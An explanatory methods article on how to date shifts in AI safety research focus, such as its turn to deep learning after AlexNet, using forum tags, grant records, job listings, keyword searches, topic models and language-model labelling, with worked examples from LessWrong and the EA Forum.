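# Measuring shifts in research focus from forum posts, grant records and job postings

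## What it means to date a shift in a research field

When a research field changes what it works on, the change appears in dated records such as forum posts, grants, papers, author lists and job advertisements. Dating the shift means assigning it a year or month from those records, using a rule that someone else could apply to the same records and get the same answer.

In 2012 the neural network AlexNet beat its rivals in an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Over the following years deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, became the main approach in AI. An obvious question about AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is when its researchers turned to deep learning and how anyone could tell.

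Much of the field's technical work at the time had little to do with neural networks. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describe the research of the 2000s as reasoning about idealised rational agents, using tools from decision theory and probability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, turned this approach into a written research programme, now known as agent foundations. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, asked how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, which decision procedure an ideal agent would follow, how to reason about logical claims without being able to work out every consequence, and how to reason reliably about agents more intelligent than the reasoner. They wanted to develop the theory first, and drew an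 analogy with Claude Shannon's 1950 account of chess as a tree of moves. The full tree is far too large to build, but without Shannon's account one could hardly justify confidence in any practical chess program. They chose problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would face, so a researcher who accepted their argument had no particular reason to change direction because of AlexNet, and a long delay before such a change does not necessarily mean that the researcher failed to notice AlexNet.

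The field turned to experiments on trained networks. Burden et al. list interpretability (working out what the parts of a network compute), debate (two language models argue in front of a human judge) and benchmarks that measure unsafe behaviour in small simulated worlds. They also point out that some researchers, including MIRI's, stayed with mathematics, so dating the shift means dating a change in the field's mix of work.

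Burden et al. start the field's present era shortly after 2014, the year Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out. In *AGI Safety*, Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI describes a shift since 2016. These accounts may not conflict, because Burden et al. refer to new money, new people and a growing amount of empirical work, while Gleave refers to the safety teams that leading AI developers set up and to interest among machine learning academics. Both dates are informal, since neither account gives a criterion for deciding which year counts as the start.

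### From records to a lag

Dating a shift takes five steps: collecting dated records, deciding which concern the topic, forming a time series from those, applying a rule that yields an onset date, and subtracting the date of the reference event, here AlexNet. Careful people can make different choices at each step.

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, took the first three steps for alignment research, the part of AI safety that tries to get AI systems to act as people intend. The first choice is which records to collect. They gathered forum posts, papers, blogs, books, newsletter summaries, interview transcripts and wiki entries, but limited their trend analysis to one forum and one paper archive because those two held a large portion of the published work in a consistent format. Completeness matters as much as breadth, because missing records can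 look like a decline in research. Their count of papers dropped sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing. They suspected a problem with their data because they had extended a collection from 2020 by hand. When they trained software to find more relevant papers, the paper count rose about as fast as the forum count.

Records can also carry more than one date. Börner, Scrivner and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things*, compared 32,716 papers with 4,497 awards from the US National Science Foundation. The awards were all active at some time between 1998 and 2017, and 325 had begun before 1998. Researchers can count a grant once, in the year it starts, or in every year it runs. With the second method, a topic stays in the data for years after the funder has stopped making new awards for it.

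The researcher must next decide which documents are on topic, by searching for words, relying on labels that readers have attached, training a classifier, or reading everything. Word searches can return irrelevant documents. Börner and colleagues had to discard 64 false positives for "IoT", their abbreviation for the internet of things, which stands for interocular transfer in vision research. The problem is harder in AI safety, where a post about learning human preferences may concern neural networks without naming them. A search can also miss work that predates the name it uses. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the Soares and Fallenstein agenda under a different title. MIRI added "agent foundations" to the title only in 2016, to distinguish the agenda from a second one on machine learning, so a title search for the phrase would miss the agenda as it first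 appeared. A loose definition of the topic generally catches stray early mentions and tends to give an earlier date than a strict one.

The remaining choices are easier to see with numbers. Take an invented forum whose members gradually become interested in neural networks:

| Year | All posts | Posts on neural networks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 2013 | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| 2014 | 150 | 6 | 4% |
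| 2015 | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| 2016 | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| 2017 | 400 | 60 | 15% |

The third column gives the count, which is the number of items on the topic in a period. Dividing it by the total number of items in the same record and period gives the share. Either series can serve as an indicator, meaning a series drawn from one kind of record and used as a sign of attention. The count and the share can change at different rates. From 2013 to 2014 the count doubled, but the share rose only from 3% to 4% because the total number of items on the forum grew by half.

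Suppose the rule is "the first year in which the share reaches 10% and does not fall back". The onset date is then 2016, which gives a lag of four years behind AlexNet. If the rule is instead the first year with at least ten posts on the topic, the same posts give 2015 and a lag of three years. Neither threshold is wrong, but trying several and reporting the most striking one would be cheating.

The reference event is also a choice. Measuring lags from 2012 assumes that AI safety researchers could have seen then how far neural networks would go. If we measure instead from 2016, when a neural-network system beat a champion Go player, every lag shrinks by four years, and the invented forum counts as having responded at once.

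A lag can also separate two indicators. If grants for neural-network work in the same imaginary field had reached their own 10% line in 2014, posts would trail grants by two years. Instead of subtracting onset dates in this way, *A Statistical Framework for Detecting Emergent Narratives in Longitudinal Text Corpora* (2026) uses correlations. For a set of economics topics, it correlates how common a topic was in year *t* with the citations that related Nobel-recognised work received in year *t* + *ℓ*, for every *ℓ* from −10 to 10, and finds the *ℓ* at which the correlation peaks. A positive value means that the topic moved first. This method uses the whole curve and needs no threshold, but it does not give the year in which a shift began.

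### Discussed, paid for, published

"Attention" can mean what people discuss, what they are paid to do, or what they finish and publish. These can shift years apart, and each kind of record reflects one of them more closely than the others.

The main records of discussion are two linked websites. LessWrong is a public forum about reasoning and decision-making, with a strong interest in making powerful AI safe. The Alignment Forum is a narrower site for alignment researchers, which the LessWrong team runs on the same database. Its beta version appeared on 10 July 2018 and the full site on 29 October, according to the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Posts are quick to write, so they can reveal a new interest early, but a daily or weekly count can also jump without any change in what people are thinking about. In the comments under *Announcing AlignmentForum.org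 Beta*, a reader asked why so many posts had appeared that day. The answer was that participants in a MIRI summer programme had spent the day writing up their ideas. The programme had produced about two posts the year before.

The Alignment Forum also had a predecessor with a narrower subject. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) introduced a site for the problems in the institute's own agenda and similar ones. Three years later the team behind the new forum wanted a wider scope, "as the AI landscape has shifted", and MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) records that the old site's content moved across. Some of the older posts therefore come from a site for discussing agent foundations, where a scarcity of posts on deep learning is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

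Funding is harder to shift than discussion. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, publishes databases of its grants. According to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, these cover the vast majority of grants, usually within a few months. Even with funding, the start of a shift can be ambiguous. Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its support for AI safety from 2015, while *Timeline of AI safety* dates the funder's adoption of the subject as a focus area to 2016. These dates can both be right if the first marks its initial support and the second a formal priority.

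Grant records also normally leave out failed applications. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing in US research funding, avoided this problem by analysing about 5,700 confidential proposals from two universities, including unfunded ones, alongside some 131,000 public awards. Few people who want to date a shift will have access to such proposals. Without them, a rise in grants on a topic could mean that researchers had just become interested, or that they had been applying for years before the funder agreed.

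Job advertisements also reflect decisions to spend money, but at an earlier point, when an employer has decided to pay for work and has not yet found someone to do it. The usual source for AI safety is the job board of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers aimed at pressing global problems. Its staff choose which jobs to list, and they warn that the number of roles in an area fluctuates and does not indicate how important they think the area is.

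Finished papers are, in principle, the last record to show a shift in research focus. Their main record is arXiv, an open archive of more than three million papers, where researchers can post without waiting for peer review. Work funded by a grant may take years to be published. *The Rise of Large Language Models* tracked grants awarded between 2021 and 2025 and counted their publications up to November 2025, but it acknowledges that high-impact work may take longer to appear. Papers are therefore a late sign of a decision to change direction, though some of their features change earlier than others. Börner and colleagues summarise earlier work by Guo and co-authors on four emerging research areas, in which new authors arrived first, then the references became more interdisciplinary, and then the use of particular words surged. If AI safety followed the same order, the names on its papers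 would give an earlier date for the shift than the vocabulary would.

In AI safety, the line between discussion and publication is also blurred. The Alignment Forum's guide for newcomers, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, presents the site as a place to publish and as the field's archive, and Kirchner and colleagues found that a substantial portion of alignment research is published there. Posts range from passing thoughts to the final form of months of work. An analyst who counts every post as discussion and only papers as publications will misclassify some finished research, and will date the shift in published research too late if that work appeared on the forum first.

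## Deciding which documents belong to a topic

Keyword searches, language models, human readers and algorithms that group documents by vocabulary can all sort documents by topic, but all of them make mistakes. A steady rate of mistakes causes less error in dating a shift than a rate that rises or falls over the years, and the rate often changes because authors change the words they use.

### Keywords

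A keyword search takes a list of words and returns every document that contains at least one of them. It needs little computing power, and anyone can see why it returned a document and edit the list. It fails when a listed word has several meanings or falls out of use.

"Alignment" has both problems. Besides its sense in AI safety, it can mean image registration in computer vision (overlaying images so that their features match) or pairing words across languages in machine translation. Language Log (2025) found about 1.22 million scholarly search results for the word alone, across all subjects, for 2010–2014, 1.2 million for 2015–2019 and 967,000 for 2020–2024. An analyst who relied on that word would see interest falling while research on AI alignment was growing quickly.

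Searching for "AI alignment" removes most of the irrelevant results but, like searching for "agent foundations", misses work that predates the phrase. MIRI used to call its subject "Friendly AI". Rob Bensinger, answering the question *When was the term AI alignment coined*, reported that drafts of the institute's research agenda used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and "aligned AI" by 20 November. These were drafts of the same agenda, but a search for the new wording would make it look as though a new topic had appeared that autumn.

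Other people took longer to switch. According to a history in the discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the researcher Paul Christiano still preferred "AI control" in 2016, and "AI alignment" took off only in 2018, when a newsletter and the Alignment Forum adopted it. The history also mentions a 2002 paper on "value alignment" that hardly anyone cited. An analyst could therefore date the topic to 2002, 2014 or 2018, depending on the exact phrase they search for and whether they look for its first appearance or wide use.

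The change of name can also distort measurements of the field's turn to deep learning. Suppose an analyst collects every document containing "AI alignment" and calculates what share of them mention neural networks. The collection will miss much of the older theoretical work, which used the term "Friendly AI". The remaining documents are mostly recent, so the field can seem to have worked on neural networks almost from the start.

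Adding synonyms helps, but people are bad at thinking of them. In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, King, Lam and Roberts (2017) asked 43 people, mostly politics students, for words that would pick out posts about Obamacare from 10,000 tweets containing "healthcare". The group came up with 149 different words, 66% of which appeared on only one list, and no two lists were the same. In a similar exercise on the Boston Marathon bombing, the average mood of the tweets depended heavily on whose list the researchers used to retrieve them.

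King and colleagues also note that changes in wording are often not random. Supporters of gay marriage began to say "marriage equality", so a search for the older phrase loses supporters faster than opponents. Something similar could happen in AI safety if the people who adopted "alignment" early also changed topic early. King and colleagues suggest using software to propose words from the documents, since people recognise a relevant word much more easily than they recall one. Forum tags can also group posts that use different names for the same topic. For example, the *AI* tag on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, covers "Friendly AI", "AI Safety" and "AI Alignment".

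### Human labels

Human readers can label documents using written criteria, and can recognise a topic whatever terms a document uses for it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, still needed a keyword search to get a manageable number of papers to read. They combined terms for AI with safe\*, robust\* and align\*, where the asterisk stands for any ending, and found 2,666 papers. They added 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. After reading titles and abstracts, and then full texts, they kept 383.

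A paper was kept only if it focused on AI, stated a clear need for safe AI algorithms as part of its motivation, and offered something beyond one narrow application. The motivation test depends on what authors write in their introductions. If mentioning safety becomes fashionable, more papers will pass it even though their experiments haven't changed.

Readers also classify documents differently from one another, and a single reader's judgments can change over time. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh revised their keywords as they read, and they acknowledge some annotator bias in their labels. Hindsight is a particular risk when dating a shift, because a reader who knows that deep learning took over may see early signs of it in an ambiguous post from 2013. Hiding the dates and shuffling the documents would reduce this bias.

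### Topic models

A topic model groups words without labelled examples. The standard one is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan introduced in 2003. The researcher supplies the documents and the number of topics. LDA does not use word order or document dates, as Goldstone and Underwood explain in *What Can Topic Models of PMLA Teach Us About the History of Literary Scholarship?*

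Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) models each document as a mix of several topics, with certain words more likely in each topic. One common way to fit it starts by assigning every word to a topic at random. The method then goes through the words many times and reassigns each one, with a higher probability for topics that are already common in the same document and already contain many copies of the same word. Words that tend to occur together gradually end up in the same topic.

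A topic model produces a weighted list of words for each topic and a set of proportions for each document, such as 70% one topic and 30% another. A person then reads the lists and names the topics. Averaging a topic's proportion over all the documents from a year gives its share for that year.

In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008) applied topic models to about 12,500 papers in computational linguistics. A topic they named "probabilistic models" began to rise around 1988, so they checked the ten papers from that year that scored highest on this topic and a related one, classification. Six were about speech or came from authors who had published on speech recognition, which suggests that the new methods came from that field. Checking the papers that account for a change in a topic's trend is useful with any of these methods.

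The procedure involved a lot of human judgement, although it is usually described as unsupervised. Hall and colleagues ran 100 topics, kept 36 that seemed relevant, chose seed words by hand for 10 more, and ran the model again. *Uncovering shifts in the history of Physics education* (2025) lists further choices, such as how much the topics may overlap and which common words to remove. *Alignment* was among the top words of Hall and colleagues' statistical machine translation topic, so LDA can separate different senses of a word when the surrounding words differ.

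The most serious weakness of topic models for dating shifts is that a topic's meaning can change partway through the period. Schmidt (2013), in *Words Alone*, fitted 125 topics to about 3,500 articles of literary scholarship and compared each topic's top words before and after its median year. One topic's top words included "grant", "state" and "twain". Before 1959 the topic was apparently about land-grant universities, and the degree names "BS" and "BA" ranked third and fourth. Afterwards it was about Mark Twain, and the degree names ranked 115th and 570th. A line chart would have shown one continuous subject. Schmidt chose the example as one of the worst and used default settings, but other topics in the model had the same problem.

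An AI safety topic with top words such as "agent", "utility" and "reward" might drift this way, from decision theory to neural networks that learn from rewards. Its share could stay flat during the shift the analyst wants to date. New vocabulary could also cause the opposite error by splitting one subject into two topics, one that disappears and one that replaces it. Some versions of LDA allow topics to change over time, but Hall and colleagues decided against one of them because it penalises large changes from year to year. This penalty would tend to smooth out an abrupt shift.

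### Language-model coding

A language model takes a document and written instructions and returns a label, sometimes with a reason. It needs no labelled training set, unlike the classifier that Kirchner and colleagues trained on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. It can also use context to tell which kind of alignment an abstract is about.

Labels that look convincing can still lead to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models, and about half with the smaller ones. Newer models probably label more accurately, but accuracy explained only a small part of the risk of a wrong conclusion. The kind of task mattered more, and conclusions near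 the threshold of statistical significance were wrong almost 70% of the time.

Baumann and colleagues also showed that a researcher could easily cheat by picking among the models and a few rewordings of the instructions, producing a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed. Someone who wants a shift to fall on a particular date could make the same kind of choices, which is a good reason to fix the model and the instructions before looking at the series.

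In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva and Oduro studied how research on AI safety and AI ethics deals with racial harm. They collected 69,344 papers published between 2020 and 2025 from ten conferences and dropped 54 that had no usable abstract. They classified the remaining 69,290 in two stages, using titles and abstracts.

Silva and Oduro first used a cheap screen to classify every paper as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. They tuned it for recall, preferring to let in a doubtful paper rather than lose a relevant one. It kept 8,374 papers, 5,202 on ethics and 3,172 on safety. A related model with longer instructions then classified the concern in each of these papers as a side note, a goal equal to others, or the main goal. Dropping the papers where it was a side note left 6,408, with 4,226 on ethics and 2,182 on safety. The two-stage design cost about 81% less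 than running the long instructions on every paper.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also used two stages. They started with keyword lists, then added a language model as a second filter because the lists let through so many irrelevant papers. A keyword screen will miss any paper that uses none of the listed words, and the second stage cannot recover it.

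### Measuring agreement

To test their labels, Silva and Oduro ran a second model from a different developer on samples of 400 papers for the screen and 454 for the later coding. Simple agreement between two labellers can be misleading. If 95% of papers are off topic, two labellers who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time without having any skill. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

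$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of papers on which the labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

The two models agreed on whether to keep or drop a paper at the screen for 98% of papers, with a very good kappa of 0.89. They agreed less often about centrality, on 85% of papers, and kappa was only 0.46.

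Kappa is much lower than the raw agreement of 85% because both models passed most of the papers and would often agree by chance. The study's own model passed 77% of the papers, and the published figures imply that the second model passed about 91%. If both had passed papers at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.77 × 0.91 + 0.23 × 0.09, or about 72% of papers. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.46.

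Silva and Oduro reply that kappa is known to fall sharply when one label dominates, and they also report Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this. AC1 has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement at $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of yes answers. With $\pi$ at about 0.84, chance agreement is only 27% and AC1 is 0.79.

This defence is reasonable, but the models still disagreed on 15% of papers, almost always because the second model confirmed a paper that the first had rejected. If the second model had done the coding, it would have confirmed about 7,600 papers instead of 6,408, a rough estimate based on a sample of 454.

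One of the two authors then labelled all 131 cases in which the models disagreed on an important label. The human label matched the study's label in 96 (73%). On centrality it matched in 29 of 34, which supports the stricter judgement. On the screen it matched in only 12 of 30. In the other 18, the study had kept a paper that the human would have dropped, as expected from a screen tuned for recall.

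The check has limits, which Silva and Oduro partly acknowledge. It cannot find papers that both models got wrong in the same way, and because it used only one human, it cannot measure how much people would disagree. The human also used the same definitions as the models, so the check tests whether the models applied the definitions correctly, but not whether the definitions were good. The published agreement figures also don't separate early years from late ones, which is the breakdown someone dating a shift would most want.

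### Errors that move the date

A hypothetical forum with 1,000 posts a year shows why the timing of errors matters. One search misses 20% of the relevant posts every year. Another looks for a new term, and misses 80% of the relevant posts up to 2017 but 10% in 2018.

| Year | Posts really on the topic | Search that always misses a fifth | Search for the new term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
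| 2015 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 2016 | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| 2017 | 320 | 256 | 64 |
| 2018 | 340 | 272 | 306 |

Suppose we date the shift to the year with the largest rise. The correct year is 2016. The search with the constant error also gives 2016, because it lowers every count by the same proportion. The search for the new term gives 2018, when interest barely changed and most of the apparent rise came from people adopting the term.

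Constant errors are harmless only under some rules for dating a shift. If an analyst dates the shift to the first year with at least 250 relevant posts, the true date is still 2016, but the search that always misses a fifth of them gives 2017. Fixed thresholds are sensitive to the level of a series, so an analyst who uses one also needs to measure that level accurately.

The best protection is to have people label a random sample from each period and then compare error rates between periods. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) found that its models systematically overused some labels and underused others, and tested corrections against trends from 2,184 human-labelled passages. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software that uses a human-labelled subset to adjust the final statistics.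 But if all the human labels come from recent years, the correction may be wrong for older documents with different vocabulary.

Baumann and colleagues found that correction could reduce false positives to the intended rate but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points, so an analyst who applies it may fail to detect a real but modest shift. They also found that 100 human labels, used alone, often protected better against false positives than a far larger number of uncorrected machine labels.

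### What counts as safety

Even a perfect classifier depends on how the topic is defined, and researchers disagree about what AI safety includes. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition centred on highly capable systems, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, because AI companies use something similar in their own safety policies. They put general robustness and most explanation methods under reliability rather than safety. Roytburg and Miller count robustness and interpretability as safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's definition is broader still, and the largest group of papers in their review deals with noisy data and outliers.

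The definition of a topic can greatly change how much research is counted under it. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety and found that only 27.3% were safety under Silva and Oduro's scheme. Of the rest, 31.0% fell under reliability, 32.1% under general machine learning and 9.6% under ethics. Some of the general machine learning papers used safety vocabulary in an unrelated sense, so definitions explain only part of the difference.

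Whether the two series date a shift differently depends on the dating rule. In Silva and Oduro's data, the confirmed share of safety papers is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the screened share in every year, so both series rise most between 2023 and 2024, when the confirmed share went from 1.5% to 4.0%. Dating the shift to the first year a series reaches 2.5% would give 2024 for the confirmed series and 2023 or earlier for the screened one. The two series are also not independent, since a paper that the screen wrongly dropped is missing from both.

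Removing a subject can also change the growth rate. Interpretability and related work made up 55.9% of confirmed safety papers in 2020 but 32.5% in 2025. Safety's share of all papers grew about 13-fold over the period with that group included and about 20-fold without it, though the second figure starts from only about 15 papers.

One of the rules for borderline cases probably affects when safety research appears to grow. Under this rule, research on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to cause errors) counts as reliability if it concerns a narrow image model and as safety if it concerns a large language model. If a group attacked image classifiers in 2021 and chatbots in 2024, only its later work would count as safety, even though it was asking the same kind of question. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming, the deliberate search for ways to make a model misbehave, account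 for 549 of the 2,182 confirmed safety papers, so the rule could have contributed noticeably to the recent rise.

A fair test of two definitions would apply both to the same papers over the same years. Comparing the dates when separate studies report growth doesn't do this. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used a broad definition and saw growth from 2016, while Silva and Oduro used a narrow one and saw a steep rise after 2023. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search ended in November 2023, and Silva and Oduro's papers start in 2020, so neither study could have found the other's date.

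The definition of AI safety could affect the field's measured lag behind AlexNet more than the choice of classifier does. Much of the research on adversarial attacks concerns deep neural networks. If the people doing that research count as part of AI safety, part of the field was working on deep learning from the time they started, and the lag is short. If AI safety in those years means mainly MIRI and others concerned with advanced future systems, the lag is longer, because many of them were working on agent foundations.

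## Counting posts and tags on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Anyone can query the database behind LessWrong and the Alignment Forum through a public interface. A query for a post can return its text, date, author, score, tags and comments, and each comment has its own date, author and score. Readers' votes raise or lower the score, which the sites call karma.

An automated download in May 2026 collected 45,933 LessWrong posts by 6,581 authors, along with 906,338 comments. It left out drafts, unlisted posts, posts that moderators had not approved, and shortform, the site's name for brief informal posts. Omitting shortform could make a shift appear later than it began, because people may try out a new interest there before writing a full post about it. Moderators review every newcomer's first contribution, according to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how LessWrong users discuss AI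 risk. A topic that attracts many newcomers may therefore lose more posts to moderation than other topics.

The crawl has no column for tags. An analyst can search its text for keywords, but has to get the tags from the site itself.

### Building a monthly series

Turning tagged posts into a monthly share takes five steps:

1. Download the date, score, author and tags of every post, including posts with no tags, which belong in the total.
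2. Choose the set of tags that defines the topic, and count a post once if it has any of them.
3. Sort the posts into months by posting date.
4. Choose a minimum score, if any, and apply it both to the posts on the topic and to the total.
5. Divide the first number by the second for each month, and record the day of the download.

The second step needs a set of tags because the site does not add a broad tag when someone applies a narrow one. Soon after the tags appeared, a reader looked under "AI Alignment" for "That Alien Message", a well-known story about AI, and could not find it because it had only the narrower tag "AI Boxing". A series built on the broad tag alone would have missed the story until somebody noticed the omission.

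The download date matters because tags keep changing. Users vote on how relevant each tag is to a post, and *Quick Guide to Tagging* explains that a user can remove a tag by voting it down. Two analysts who run the same query a year apart may get different counts for 2013.

The two forums also overlap. Every Alignment Forum post is on LessWrong too, so adding their counts together would count those posts twice.

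### How old posts got their tags

LessWrong introduced its current tags in 2020, eight years after AlexNet. Almost every tag on a post from the years when AI safety might have been turning to deep learning was therefore chosen later, by someone who knew how deep learning had turned out. The original site also had tags, but no good way to filter posts by them. When a reader asked in 2020 about recovering the old tags, a LessWrong team member thought they survived on the old wiki and said the team would probably import about 100 articles from it.

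LessWrong's *Wiki/Tagging* page gives the date of each announcement. The site introduced its first tag on 21 March 2020 to help readers manage posts about the coronavirus, which had grown to half of all new posts. General tags followed on 22 April. Ruby (2020), a member of the team, explained in *Feature Update* that any user could then apply a tag but only moderators could create one. From 9 July, all users could create tags.

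On 28 July the team asked users to tag the archive. *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread* (2020) set a target of 4,735 posts, all those with more than 25 karma, and *Tagging Progress at 100%* (2020) announced on 22 August that each had at least one tag. By then users had applied 15,440 tags to 8,022 posts, or about two per post.

A post can have a tag and still lack the right one. A volunteer in the open-call thread worried that once a post counted as tagged, nobody would come back to add the missing tags. A team member said it was fairly easy to give every post at least one of the "core tags", six broad labels that include AI, Rationality and Community. Moderators make sure that almost every post has one. More specific tags mainly help readers find good posts on a subject, so taggers concentrate on the best examples and may ignore the rest.

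The 25-karma cut-off also excluded many early posts that readers had liked just as much as later ones that passed it. An upvote on the original site was worth one point. By 2020, an ordinary upvote from most long-standing users was worth two and strong upvotes were worth more, but the team had not recalculated the old votes. A team member estimated that 25 karma in the early days was roughly equivalent to 50 in 2020. One user pointed out that some of the excluded posts had been very active and asked for a second campaign covering posts with at least 30 comments.

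These gaps would usually make a shift look later or larger than it was. If 10% of posts concerned machine learning in both 2013 and 2019, but taggers found 40% of the relevant posts from 2013 and 90% of those from 2019, the tagged share would rise from 4% to 9%. Dating the shift to the first year above 5% would then give a date for a shift that had not happened.

In January 2023 the team began using a language model to apply the core tags to new posts. *LW Filter Tags* (2023), which announced the change, explains that the model did not handle the other tags because people had not applied most of them reliably to old posts, and the team could not tell whether someone had rejected a missing tag or nobody had considered it. An analyst has the same problem. A post from 2014 without a machine learning tag might be unrelated to machine learning, or nobody might have thought to add the tag.

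The site keeps a history of tagging actions, in which the language model appears as a user called TagWrong. This history could help an analyst separate tags that people applied when a post was new from those they added years later. Posts from before 2020 would have almost no tags applied when they were new.

### The jump in AI posts in April 2022

*So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), by Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, is the best-known use of these tags to find when a change happened on the site. Raemon plotted monthly post counts for each core tag. During 2021, no core tag covered more than 30% of posts. From April 2022, the number of AI posts rose steeply, while counts for most other tags stayed about the same.

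Because the other topics held steady, the jump came from additional posts about AI. A chart of shares alone could have made it look as if the other topics had declined. For example, if AI posts doubled from 30 to 60 a month while posts on other topics stayed at 70, AI's share would rise from 30% to 46% and the other topics' combined share would fall from 70% to 54%.

A change in tagging probably did not cause the jump, which came well after the campaign to tag the archive and nine months before the language model came into use. The AI tag is also one of those that moderators check. Some AI posts still lacked the tag, however. One reader who had hidden all AI posts complained that some kept appearing because nobody had tagged them, or because they had only a machine learning tag, and described adding the AI tag by hand. If many readers did this, coverage would have improved just as the number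 of AI posts was annoying people, which would slightly exaggerate the later part of the rise.

Raemon's chart included every post with a score of zero or more. With a higher minimum score, AI's share was even larger. One possible reason is that LessWrong readers were more interested in posts about AI safety than in those about other causes, as Kniejski (2025) found in *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get* for posts that also appeared on the EA Forum. A minimum score therefore partly selects for what readers like, and raising it could make AI's share cross a fixed threshold earlier.

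Counts also depend on definitions. In a separate count, a commenter found that about 25% of posts over the previous six months were about AI. That is hard to reconcile with Raemon's description of AI "massively dominating" the site, unless the commenter used a narrower definition of AI or a different set of posts. The comment doesn't give the method.

Raemon suggested several causes. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, published a very pessimistic post about MIRI's prospects and followed it with a list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal. Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 came out around the same time. Alignment training programmes were also starting to produce full-time researchers. These events are too close together for a monthly series to separate their effects.

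Commenters disagreed about which of these mattered. One doubted that DALL-E 2 could have surprised people who already worked on alignment, and thought that MIRI had become less secretive. Another replied that MIRI's secret work was still secret. An undergraduate who had written six posts on AI safety in six months, after one post of any kind in the previous four years, attributed the increase to new funding and internships. For that author, at least, the dates of the posts are better evidence of when paid opportunities appeared than of when the author became convinced that AI was important.

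A count of Alignment Forum posts would have missed many of these writers. Only approved members can post there directly, and another commenter found that about 15% of the people who had recently posted about AI on LessWrong were members. The number of posts on the Alignment Forum therefore depends partly on how many people its administrators approve.

The April jump is a poor guide to when AI safety turned to deep learning, because the AI tag also covers alignment theory, government policy and forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. A post on agent foundations counts the same as an experiment on a language model. An analyst trying to date the change would select posts with the AI tag and then count those about neural networks.

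*From Paperclips to Bombs* applied a similar two-stage approach to another question. The researchers used the tags "ai-risk" and "alignment" to collect 901 posts by 454 authors from November 2021 to November 2023. They then classified 884 of the posts as dealing with either hypothetical dangers, such as an uncontrollable superintelligence, or practical ones, such as criminals misusing existing chatbots. A word list failed to classify 60% of the posts, so they used embeddings to compare each post with example sentences. After the release of ChatGPT, the posts shifted towards practical dangers. Counting tagged posts could not have revealed this shift, because both kinds of post had the same tags.

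### Checking the method on the EA Forum

The EA Forum runs on similar software and has its own tags, which it calls topics. An analysis of its posts from September 2014 to June 2023 found about 950 topics. The analyst plotted the 50 most common. At least one of these appeared on 92% of posts, but together they made up only 56% of all tags applied.

AI safety's share began to rise there in about autumn 2021, roughly half a year before the jump on LessWrong. The analyst smoothed the shares over six months, which can blur the start of a rise. If the smoothing averaged the months on either side of each date, a sudden jump would start to show about three months early, which would explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. The two forums also have different members, and the "AI safety" topic is narrower than LessWrong's AI tag.

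The average EA Forum post had 1.6 topics in September 2014 and 3.9 in June 2023. When people add more tags to each post, the share of posts with any particular tag tends to rise even if nobody writes about anything new. Dividing by the total number of tags instead of the number of posts would help if the extra tags are spread evenly across subjects. An analyst could also avoid the problem by counting only a few broad tags that someone checks on every post.

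The analyst was puzzled that the topic "AI risk" was prominent in mid-2022 and was then replaced by "AI safety". Taggers may have begun to prefer the second label. Counting posts with either label would remove any false decline caused by such a switch.

Another analysis grouped the topics into broad categories, compared whole years, and found no clear recent trends, although interest in AI seemed to be rising. Yearly totals can hide a change that starts in the autumn. A reader also objected that the analyst had put nuclear security and similar topics under "catastrophic risks" rather than long-term risks, which made interest in the long-term future look smaller than it was.

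The EA Forum's early tag data are incomplete, as LessWrong's are. *Forum update* (2020) announced the tags around the beginning of June 2020, nearly six years into the 106-month period. During a later campaign, announced in *The EA Forum Editing Festival has begun*, a user noted that many old posts had no tags or lacked tags created after the posts were written. The 106-month analysis also found so many untagged posts in the early years that the analyst recommended searching titles and text instead.

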